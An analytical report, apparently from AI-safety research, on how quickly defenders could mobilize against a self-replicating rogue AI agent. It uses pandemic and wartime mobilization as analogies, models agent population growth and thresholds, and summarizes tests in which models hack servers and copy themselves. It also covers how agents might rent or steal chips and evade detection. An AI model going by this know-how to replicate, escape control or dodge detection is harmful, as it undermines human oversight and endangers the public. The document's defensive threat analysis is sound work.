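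A vaccine company normally finishes one step before it pays for the next, because each step is expensive and the vaccine could fail at any of them. Warp Speed took on much of that financial risk, so companies could start large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. Every company that had begun final-stage trials by January 2021 had also started them before finishing its first-stage trials. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing second-stage results before starting the final stage, but that this time they took three weeks.

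It is hard to say how much time all this saved. The health department thought that overlapping the trials alone could save months. As a rough estimate, paying for manufacturing in advance probably saved another four to six months, assuming that companies would otherwise have waited for the results in November 2020 before starting to build up production. The program doesn't deserve all the credit, because Pfizer paid for its own development and production. But in July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses if the vaccine was authorized, which assured the company of a customer.

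Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses arrived on time, but companies had released only 63.7 million by January 31. Before the pandemic, most vaccine factories were already busy making other products, much as most AI chips are already in use now. Few plants could fill and seal the vials. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The government put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts and asked the military to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants. Because the government paid early, companies could start production before they had trial results, but they were still short of materials and trained people.

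Defenders against a rogue agent could overlap their work in a similar way. They could start clearing chips and requesting network access as soon as an alert looked serious, while investigators were still looking for its cause. Many of those alerts would be false, so someone would have to be willing to pay for a lot of wasted preparation.

### Tests and ventilators

The United States began developing a diagnostic test about as early as a vaccine, and a test doesn't need a long human trial. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, started work on one in mid-January 2020, and doctors diagnosed the first American case on January 20. The regulator authorized the test on February 4. The CDC then sent kits to public health laboratories, and within days many found that the kits didn't work properly.

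*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's inspector general, attributes the failure to poor checks inside the agency. Some hospitals and universities could have made their own tests, but the emergency rules required them to get authorization first. The regulator relaxed that requirement on February 29, shortly after approving a way to use the CDC's kits without the faulty part.

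The country therefore lost about three weeks. If infections were doubling every three or four days at that stage, they would have grown between 38-fold and 128-fold in that time. Public health laboratories depended on a single test from one agency in February, whereas Warp Speed later backed six vaccines.

Laboratories then expanded testing quickly, but at first the virus spread faster. The epidemiologists Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated that the share of infections the country was confirming fell from 18 percent on March 15 to less than 10 percent on March 30. Defenders who tracked only the number of tests would have thought they were catching up.

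General Motors had never made ventilators, but it quickly converted a car parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana, with the help of Ventec, a small company that already had a working design. According to Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of april*, the two companies first talked on March 17, 2020, had a plan to obtain every part by March 23, and had crews preparing the plant on March 25. They began this work before they had a government contract, which came on April 8. The first ventilators reached hospitals a month after the first call, whereas Ford had needed 17 months to get from bare ground to its first bomber at Willow Run.

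Even so, most of the ventilators came too late for the first wave. American deaths peaked in mid- to late April. General Motors expected to ship just over 600 of the 30,000 machines, about 2 percent, by the end of that month. The contract required 6,132 by June 1, according to a summary by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The company planned to finish almost half the order by the end of June. General Motors (2020) announced that it had delivered the last one on August 31, on schedule.

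When the government signed the contract, Michigan Public (2020) pointed out that most of the ventilators would arrive well after the projected peak but could still fill the national stockpile. Doctors also needed fewer ventilators than planners had feared.

The plant conversion went about as well as anyone could have hoped, but to have about 6,000 of the new ventilators ready by April 20, the companies would have had to start six weeks earlier, in the first days of February. The United States then had about a dozen confirmed cases, and it would have been very hard to persuade a car company to convert a plant on that evidence.

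### What a week was worth

The fastest large-scale response to COVID-19 was social distancing. It required no factories or clinical trials, so its timing depended mostly on when people recognized the danger and officials decided to act. In May 2020, Pei, Kandula and Shaman of Columbia University estimated what difference an earlier start would have made.

Researchers modeled how COVID-19 spread within and between 3,142 American counties, using data on commuting and other travel. They fitted the model to daily reported cases and deaths from February 21 to May 3, 2020, to estimate how the transmission rate changed as people stayed home. Then they reran the model as if the changes that began on March 15 had begun on March 8 or March 1.

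Starting the response one week earlier would have avoided 56.5 percent of confirmed cases and 54 percent of deaths by May 3, figures that the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium also reports in its review. The 54 percent is about 35,000 deaths, with a 95 percent range of roughly 28,000 to 42,000. Starting two weeks earlier would have avoided about 58,000 deaths, or 89 percent. In the New York area, starting one week earlier would have avoided 86 percent of deaths.

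These large effects follow from simple arithmetic. If a given set of measures stops growth in the same way whenever it starts, starting a week earlier means starting with fewer infections, and every later figure shrinks in proportion. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, which examined Spain's first wave, states that responding one doubling time later leads to twice as many infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

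We can also infer the doubling time from the estimates. The table does this for the American figures and for England, using *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. We calculated the last two columns from the one-week results.

| Place | Cases avoided by starting one week earlier | Cases avoided by starting two weeks earlier | Growth during the lost week | Doubling time |
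|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.5% | 89.0% | 2.3-fold | 5.8 days |
| New York area | 83.3% | 97.5% | 6-fold | 2.7 days |
| England | 74% | 93% | 3.8-fold | 3.6 days |

If New York's cases grew sixfold in one week, they should have grown 36-fold in two, so starting two weeks earlier should have avoided about 97 percent of them. The full model gives 97.5 percent. The same calculation gives 93 percent for England, matching what researchers there found. It works less well for the United States as a whole, where outbreaks in different counties were at different stages.

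A week mattered this much only because the doubling time was so short. If a threat doubles every three days, a week's delay makes it about five times as large, but if it doubles every 30 days, the same delay adds only about 18 percent. Earlier action could also have shortened the response. In the English estimate, starting a week earlier would have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

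These numbers are best treated as upper limits on what was realistic. The American model assumes that people would have changed their behavior just as much a week earlier, when officials had counted only about 20 deaths. Pei, Kandula and Shaman acknowledged that uncertainty, economic worries and slow administration would have hindered an earlier response. The count also stops on May 3, and some of the people who avoided infection by then would have caught the virus later. But even if only half of the benefit was achievable, few other changes would have saved as many lives that spring.

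People also had to act on old information. In the model, it took an average of nine days from when somebody became contagious until the case appeared in official figures. With a doubling time of three days, infections grow eightfold in that time. When the researchers simulated counties lifting their restrictions on May 4, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks while infections were already rising again. In these simulations, taking three weeks to respond instead of two led to about 32,000 more deaths across the counties by July 1. A count of a rogue agent's known copies would also be out of date, because defenders would need time to find each copy.

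Distancing gave slower measures time to arrive, though it couldn't end the pandemic. If infections doubled every three days, 100,000 would become 100 million in about a month, long before any vaccine was ready. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that behavior changes and vaccination together saved close to 800,000 American lives by February 2024. Either alone would have saved far fewer, because distancing mostly postponed infections, and without it most people would have caught the virus before vaccines arrived. Restricting who can rent large numbers of chips might similarly slow a rogue agent. It wouldn't remove any copies, but it could make their number double more slowly while defenders built tools to remove them.

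### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, during Britain's presidency of the G7, governments and drug companies adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, counting from the release of the virus's genome, the 100 days would have ended on April 20, 2020. Even a vaccine authorized that day would have come at about the peak of the first American wave, with most of the manufacturing and distribution still to do. The target also doesn't count the time before anyone identifies the threat.

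The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat published its latest progress report, the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), in January. In its announcement, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the secretariat calls the world's readiness "increasingly fragile" and finds that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox and Ebola, exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access. The secretariat considers the 100-day target out of reach in many regions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. ANRS MIE's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission* (2026) mentions some progress, but also uneven investment and too few new products in development. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

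The technical side looks more promising. Peralta Alvarez and colleagues have since shortened their process and think they could release a first batch for human trials within about 60 days of receiving a new virus's genome. They allow 14 days to make the DNA, 15 to grow the starting virus, 7 to test it, 7 for production and filling, and 17 for final tests and shipping. That would leave 40 days for human trials, far too few for ones like those of 2020. Regulators would probably have to rely on earlier trials of a similar vaccine against a related virus.

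The 60-day schedule would also require someone to commit money to production within about 12 days of the genome release, when it is usually unclear whether an outbreak will become an emergency. In 2020 that deadline would have fallen on January 23, when the United States had one confirmed case.

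## Estimating how fast a rogue agent could grow

How early defenders have to commit depends on how fast the threat grows. Epidemiologists could work out the doubling time of COVID-19 from case counts. Nobody has counts of rogue AI agents, so estimates of their growth have to come from models, laboratory tests, and the cost and supply of what an agent needs.

A rogue agent could grow by running more copies, by making each copy more capable, or by producing physical goods such as robots and chips. Copying a model onto a suitable machine takes less than an hour. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish doubles about every four months, and an automated economy might double about once a year. The number of copies therefore matters most during the mobilization window.

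### A model of agents that multiply

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrowed an equation from ecology to ask when a group of rogue agents would grow and when it would die out. They count "units". A unit is a running AI system that has what it needs to help add more units, so a set of files on a stolen server doesn't count until the copy is working. The equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

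- N is the number of units, and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τ is the average length of one attempt to add units.
- p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N units succeeds.
- κ is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds for each existing unit.
- μ is the fraction of existing units lost during one attempt, for example because defenders shut them down or their money runs out.

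Suppose 1,000 agents each make one attempt a day, with κ = 1, p = 0.3 and μ = 0.2. On average they gain 300 units a day and lose 200, so their number grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week.

Since N and τ are positive, the population grows only if the bracket is positive, which means κp(N) > μ, or

p(N) > μ/κ

If the agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success however many others there were. A group of ten and a group of ten thousand would then grow or shrink at the same percentage rate. Computer viruses have a similar threshold. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Kephart and White showed that a virus persists only if it spreads fast enough relative to how fast people clean infected machines. In networks with a few very well-connected machines, that threshold falls toward zero.

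Cooperation makes the size of the group matter. Agents that share discoveries can divide up a search for weaknesses, so a large group succeeds more often than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, in which each further level costs several times as much work as the last. With some further assumptions, this gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

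Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of some tested size N₀, and β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Smaller groups lose units faster than they add them and die out, while larger groups grow even though no single agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

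In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 percent of the time, but they would need to succeed 20 percent of the time to grow. With β = 0.035, the critical population is about 463. The laboratory would be right that 16 agents can't sustain themselves, but 500 of the same agents could.

The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If defenders raised μ/κ from 0.2 to 0.3, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka also fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a hacking benchmark, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, that range puts the threshold between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark didn't test whether agents could add more agents. The equation is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting the threshold.

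Growth can also be slow at first after the population crosses the threshold. With κ = 1 and one attempt a day, 1,000 agents in the worked example would take about a month to double, and 10,000 would take about eight and a half days. Defenders who notice the growth may therefore have time to push the population back below the threshold.

Nobody has tested groups of agents of the relevant size. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in 2026, but its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled settings and re-estimate the threshold for every new model.

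### When resources run out or losses change

The basic model assumes that suitable machines never become scarce, so κ stays constant, but agents would take the easiest machines first. A simple way to model scarcity is to let κ fall in proportion to the share of suitable machines already taken. If κ starts at 1, p is 0.4 and μ is 0.2, growth stops when agents hold half of the suitable machines. An agent that could use only a few thousand poorly protected servers would then stop at a few thousand copies, however fast it grew at first.

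The model also assumes that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the number already there. This makes sense if the agents find a flaw in widely used software and can all exploit it at once. If each success gives access to only one server, a joint attempt adds one unit however large the group is, and growth isn't exponential.

Agents may also interfere with one another. Crawley and Tanaka worked through a version in which coordination takes so much effort that large groups do less useful work than medium-sized ones. In their example, populations between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow, while smaller and larger ones shrink. Agents could avoid the upper limit by splitting into independent groups.

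The other main assumption is that μ stays constant, so each agent runs the same risk of removal whatever the population's size. If a larger population attracts more attention, μ rises with N and growth slows. But μ could also fall as N rises, if defenders can find and shut down only a fixed number of copies in a given time. If they can remove 50 a day, a population of 100 loses half its members daily and a population of 10,000 loses 0.5 percent. A critical population then exists even without cooperation. If the agents add 10 percent a day, defenders can eliminate them only while there are fewer than 500 copies. This seems the more worrying case, because most organizations can't enlarge their security teams quickly.

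### Replication in tests

The equation matters only if AI systems can add working copies. In 2025 the evidence covered separate steps of replication. RepliBench, a set of tests from that year, divided replication into 20 families of tasks, such as obtaining computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of those families. These results were weak evidence about the whole process, because an agent that completes each of five steps half the time completes all five only about 3 percent of the time.

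In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported tests of the whole process, from breaking into a server to running a working copy of a model on it. The table gives success rates, excluding runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Release | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
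| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they copied a freely downloadable model. A smaller downloadable model, which runs on a single chip, copied itself in 33 percent of runs. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, the small model spread to three more machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start.

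If each copy of an agent tried to copy itself once an hour, succeeded a third of the time and was never lost, the number of copies would double about every two hours. Within about two days there would be a copy for each of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. This wouldn't happen, so something other than copying time must limit growth. The tests gave the agent targets it would otherwise struggle to find. It knew where each one was, and each had suitable chips, a simple flaw and no active defenses. When each copy also had to start the next attack by itself, the success rate fell to about 6 percent.

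In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a self-copying agent spread through a larger, isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, the agent spread to about 20 machines on average. Going from one copy to about 20 in a week is equivalent to doubling about every day and a half, but the number of copies rose at a roughly steady rate and then slowed. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth.

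These conditions also favored the agent. Every machine had at least one known weakness, and none ran security software. The copies mostly shared a central pool of chips, so Guan and colleagues warn that they may have spread faster than they would have if the agent had needed to find all its own chips. In a separate test, setting up the model on a newly captured chip worked 69 percent of the time. But the agent used a small model from 2025, and better models would presumably fail less often.

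A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its weakest grade, because the two studies it considered had conflicting results. The review came out in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement in the table. Its criticism of artificial test conditions still applies. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to fix this weakness responsibly, since the most realistic test would be releasing an agent on the open internet.

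Even an agent that can replicate may not try to. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues note that the institute reported no spontaneous attempts. The lack of such reports would offer little reassurance if somebody released an agent with instructions to spread.

### The rogue-replication scenario

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative branch of the AI 2027 scenario, written by a different author. In it, rogue agents start to spread in mid-2026 after a company lets anyone download a sufficiently capable model. There are about 100,000 by November 2026, 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

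These figures imply that growth slows sharply. If the first 100,000 all came from one copy in early July, their number doubled about every eight days. If people launched a thousand copies at the start, it doubled about every 20 days. The doubling time then rises to roughly six weeks during the next tenfold increase, and to three or four months in the last step, as governments shut agents down and chips become harder to get.

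No such takeoff is on record. Crawley and Tanaka wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet observed one, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident involved agents on OpenAI's own machines, not a growing population of escaped copies. Some agents could be running unnoticed on rented servers, but the scenario also included a brief public panic and governments hastily forming teams to hunt the agents, which would have been hard to miss.

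The scenario was more accurate about capability. It placed the first AI able to replicate without human control in early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, succeeded in most of its test runs. Those tests used weak targets, which may explain much of the gap between the scenario and events. The scenario also counts agents that still follow instructions from the people who launched them, including money-making agents and government cyberweapons. Its figure of 100,000 agents thus depends partly on how many people choose to release them, which a doubling time doesn't account for.

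### Karnofsky's population argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a capable person, because there could be so many of them. He supports this with a calculation: training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have enough chips to run a huge number of copies.

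Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That number equals about 6 percent of the world's working-age population of roughly 5 billion. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and could look for ways to run on fewer, so their number could reach billions.

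Karnofsky's arithmetic is right, but it applies to a large future stock of chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 300 million copies would need about 30 million H100-equivalents running at full speed, nearly twice as many as were running at the end of 2025. Chips run below full speed in practice, so the copies would need even more of them. The earlier estimate of 14 million agents on about 40 percent of the world's supply works out at one or two agents per H100-equivalent, while Karnofsky's figures imply ten.

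An escaped agent leaves behind the chips used to train it. By Karnofsky's figures, an agent with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run 10,000 copies of itself, about as many as a large company has employees. The argument therefore applies most directly when a developer is already running huge numbers of AI systems and they turn against it together.

Karnofsky also considers a world with few human-level AIs, which Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In this scenario, one AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits some people, earns money and rents more servers. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading. Karnofsky argues that people might not switch the servers off, because human allies could own them or the copies could appear to be doing their assigned work. The scenario is plausible, but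 Karnofsky doesn't give a growth rate, which would depend on how quickly the copies could earn money and find chips.

### Chips, rent and detection

Suitable hardware is probably the tightest limit, because an AI model, unlike a worm, needs a machine with enough memory on its AI chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is likely finding such machines that are also reachable and poorly protected. Few servers on the internet qualify today, but capable models are shrinking and companies are installing more chips.

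The best models are harder to run. The larger downloadable model in the May tests took up 119 gigabytes and needed two H100s. A leading commercial model may need many more chips with fast connections between them, and an agent would first have to get the model's files out of the developer's systems. The agent could run more copies by switching to a smaller model, but each copy would be worse at hacking, earning money and avoiding detection.

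Renting chips avoids the search for vulnerable machines, but it costs money. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip that their small models need. At that price, 100,000 copies would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day. They would use only about 0.2 percent of the world's running AI compute, so cost would limit the population before the supply of chips did.

How fast a rogue agent that rents its computing power could grow depends on its profit. If each copy earned 10 percent more than its rent every month and spent the surplus on new copies, the number of copies would double in about seven months. With a surplus of 25 percent, it would double in about three months, and if copies earned twice their rent, it could double in one month. High profits would be hard to sustain because the copies would compete with one another and with legal AI services that do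 similar work. Theft could bring in more money for a while, but victims would report it.

Detection raises μ. Defenders can see a copying agent move very large files, start new model servers and keep chips busy, but AI companies do the same things every day. Air and colleagues cite a typical detection time of 10 days for company intrusions, several hundred times as long as an agent needs to make a copy. An agent that grew more slowly might avoid attention for longer, so the fastest growth isn't necessarily its best strategy.

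### More capable copies

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, recently shortened its estimate of this doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4. But these gains come from developers with millions of chips, and a stolen copy of a model doesn't improve when its developer trains a better one.

A rogue agent could still benefit from other people's progress by switching to newer downloadable models. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much compute each year, while the total compute for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these could multiply the number of AIs at a given level by 25 a year, doubling it every 2.6 months. An agent that never gained another chip could double its copies every 3.6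 months through the efficiency improvement alone. Defenders could do the same, so this wouldn't improve the agent's relative position.

A larger advantage would require the agent to improve AI faster than everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that AI research could sustain itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, because each improvement would then allow enough extra research to produce the next one. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance of such accelerating progress.

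That estimate concerns AI research in general, and a rogue agent would start far behind. An agent with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about 0.3 percent of the computing power that the five leading developers were probably using for research at the end of 2025. It might find one important idea by luck, but sustained improvement seems much more likely inside a laboratory. The main exception would be an agent that secretly used a laboratory's own chips.

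### Factories and robots

Physical growth is slower still. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. With 2017 production methods, output would double in about a year if the economy reinvested all of it, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested half its output, output would double in 20 months.

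These rates apply only after robots have replaced human labor. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because there are few capable robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Binder assumes no new technology, so growth could eventually be faster than these estimates, but new production methods would also need factories.

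Current robot production is a more direct guide to the early years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly output was doubling and uses mainly wartime production to estimate how much a sudden surge in demand could speed it up.

| Product | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Doubling time after a surge in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | No estimate |
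| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | 10–16 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 10–16 months |

Growth in humanoid robots starts from a very small base, and most buyers so far have wanted the robots for research or publicity. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière also found that the world's entire output of precision gears could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They assume ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Better AI could shorten some of these times, but physical steps such as setting concrete would still take time.

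A rogue agent would have to do all this while hiding, or with the help of a government or company. Until it had its own industry, it would depend on other people's power stations, spare parts and chip factories, so an attack that wrecked them could stop its own growth within weeks.

### Slow, middle and fast doubling times

The table gives three order-of-magnitude estimates for the number of copies. The last column shows how long one copy would take to become 100,000 (16.6 doublings) at a constant rate.

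| Case | Doubling time | What it assumes | Time from 1 to 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 days | The agent pays for its chips and earns about a quarter more than its rent each month, or gains mostly from cheaper models | 4.5 years |
| Middle | 10 days | It combines rented and stolen chips, and regularly loses copies to defenders | 5.5 months |
| Fast | 1 day | It finds many poorly protected AI servers, runs well on one or two chips and loses few copies | 17 days |

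The fast case is somewhat quicker than the average in the June network test and much slower than the two-hour figure from the May results. An agent might grow that fast for a few days after finding a flaw in software that many AI servers use. It is unlikely to sustain that rate, since it would need every AI chip in the world in less than a month.

The middle case has the weakest support. It is close to what the rogue-replication scenario implies for its first months, and to the 10,000-agent example in Crawley and Tanaka's model, but both use assumed inputs. The slow case follows more directly from rental prices, although nobody knows how much money an agent could earn. An agent could also move between cases, for instance by renting quietly for a year and then using what it learned to seize thousands of servers in a week.

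## What an attacker must achieve before the defender mobilizes

An agent that reached 100,000 copies in 17 days would gain little if defenders removed all of them a month later. To win, it would have to use the time before the defenders mobilized to do something their greater resources couldn't undo. Governments have faced the same problem when they planned wars around the time an enemy would need to mobilize, as Germany did in 1914 and 1941, Japan in December 1941, and Egypt and Syria in 1973. All made large early gains, but their enemies recovered.

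The table compares these campaigns with Germany's 1940 campaign against France, which did win quickly. It draws mainly on Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* and Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, and on standard histories for France and Japan.

| Attack | Window the planners assumed | Actual response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, August 1914 | About 40 days to destroy the French army before turning on Russia | Russia invaded East Prussia after 16 days | The advance failed at the Marne after six weeks |
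| Germany, May 1940 | No fixed limit | France and Britain had mobilized eight months earlier | France signed an armistice after six weeks |
| Germany, June 1941 | 11 to 14 weeks | The Soviet Union called up 5.3 million people in 9 days and formed 144 new divisions in 40 | The advance stopped outside Moscow after more than five months |
| Japan, December 1941 | Six months to a year | The United States won at Midway after six months, and its new fleet arrived from 1943 | Japan surrendered in 1945 |
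| Egypt and Syria, October 1973 | A day for Syria to take the Golan Heights, four or five for Egypt to secure its canal crossing | Israeli reserve tanks were fighting within 13 hours of the call-up | Israel was advancing on both fronts within three weeks |

### Germany in 1914 and 1941

Before 1914, Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its planners hoped to defeat France first and then move their troops east, because they thought Russia would need about six weeks to mobilize. From about 1910, German intelligence could see that Russian mobilization was getting faster, but the plan still began with France.

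Russian troops entered East Prussia on August 17, 1914, 16 days after Germany declared war, according to Mental Floss. They attacked at France's urging before they were fully ready, and Germany destroyed one of their two armies by the end of the month. But even this badly prepared response disrupted the German timetable. It led Germany to send troops east from France, as the journalist Amanda Onion points out, and those troops arrived too late for the main battle in the east and were missing at the Marne in September.

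Germany occupied most of Belgium and some of France's best industrial land, and held much of this territory for four years. But the French army survived, so France could keep fighting while its allies mobilized.

The German plan in 1941 relied instead on the Soviet government collapsing once it had lost its armies near the frontier. German intelligence thought the Red Army had 2 million soldiers, when it had more than 5 million. It also overestimated the number of Soviet units in the west by 30 to 50 percent, so a large part of the army was out of reach of the first attack.

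On July 3, Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had won the campaign within two weeks. On August 11 he noted that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Germany kept winning battles, capturing more than 600,000 soldiers at Kiev in September and 685,000 more on the way to Moscow in October. But by November its infantry divisions averaged 65 percent of full strength, and its armored divisions 35 percent.

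Megargee attributes German officers' belief that the Soviet Union would collapse to racism, since they had little other reason to think Stalin's state so weak. Germany had also planned a war of extermination, which gave the Soviets very little reason to surrender.

### The mobilization spiral of 1914

Fear of an enemy's mobilization also helped start the First World War. If each side believes that mobilizing first gives a large advantage, one country's precautions look like preparations for an attack, and its neighbors have to respond in kind. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, 1914. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and declared war on August 1 when it did not.

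German planning made the spiral worse. In 1913, according to Stein, the General Staff had dropped its plan for fighting Russia alone, so war with Russia now meant attacking France as well. That attack required German troops to capture the Belgian fortress of Liège almost immediately, which left diplomats hardly any time. German officers also calculated that Russia would be too strong to defeat by 1917. In December 1912, the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". Historians still disagree about how far these timetables pushed leaders into war and how far the leaders chose it.

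If a rogue agent saw developers building much stronger AI systems or governments preparing to hunt for escaped ones, it might reason as Moltke did and act sooner. This would usually help the defenders, because the agent would have fewer copies and less money, but it would be worse for them if the agent might otherwise have stayed harmless.

Governments could also escalate against each other. If one country suddenly took over data centers and put its military networks on alert, a rival that didn't know about the agent might think the country was preparing for war. When players in the RAND exercises blamed China, they wanted a military build-up, which could have had this effect.

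### Japan in December 1941

Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than theirs. An American embargo had cut off most of their oil, and their stocks would last perhaps two years. They planned to disable the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, seize the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia within about five months, and then defend a ring of island bases until the United States agreed to negotiate. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that he could promise success for only six months to a year.

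Japan's conquests went faster than planned. Britain surrendered Singapore after 70 days, and the Dutch East Indies fell in about three months. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the attackers left the fuel tanks and repair yards standing. Six of the eight battleships sunk or damaged there eventually returned to service.

A more thorough attack on Pearl Harbor would have delayed the American recovery but could not have prevented it. The shipyards and factories were thousands of miles out of range, and Congress had ordered much of the new fleet in 1940. Japan had counted on Americans deciding that the war wasn't worth the losses, but the attack made them far more willing to fight.

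### Egypt and Syria in October 1973

Israel depended on reservists, who needed time to reach their units. Its war plans assumed that military intelligence would give about 48 hours' warning of an attack, but Israel got less than half a day.

At 3:50 a.m. on October 6, a phone call woke Prime Minister Golda Meir with news that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. At a meeting just after 8 a.m., the defense minister wanted to call up 70,000 people and the chief of staff at least 100,000. Meir agreed to the larger number at about 9, more than five hours after the call. The attack began at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than warned. The first reserve tanks went into action on the Golan Heights at about 10:30 p.m., nearly 19 hours after the call, The Jerusalem Post reports.

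Syria planned to take the Golan Heights before Israel could mobilize, according to HistoryNet. The Jerusalem Post's *The IDF’s failure to mobilize the reserves* reports that Syria expected this to take less than 24 hours. Syria had about 1,400 tanks against Israel's 177 and nearly succeeded. By dawn it held much of the southern Golan. Israeli reservists had gone into battle without maps or machine guns, and most hadn't taken time to align their gun sights. The first company to arrive lost almost all its tanks within minutes, but it stopped the Syrian advance in that sector.

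Gawrych argues that the Golan would certainly have fallen without the tanks that the chief of staff sent there as a precaution in the ten days before the war, most of them on October 5. The chief of staff sent them while military intelligence was still advising that war was unlikely. He didn't call up the reserves on October 5, partly because a costly call-up in May had turned out to be unnecessary.

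Egypt aimed for much less than Syria did. President Anwar Sadat wanted to hold a strip of the Sinai desert and inflict enough casualties to get Israel and the United States to negotiate. Israeli planners thought Egypt would need at least 24 hours to break through the sand barrier along the Suez Canal and establish a sizable force on the other side. Egyptian engineers cut through most of the barrier with water pumps in two or three hours. Egyptian troops then stopped within range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles.

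Egypt also flew commandos behind Israeli lines by helicopter to delay the reserves. One company held up an armored brigade and destroyed a dozen tanks. By an Israeli estimate, however, Egypt lost about 1,100 of the 1,700 commandos it used in these raids, and parts of two reserve divisions still reached the front by noon the next day.

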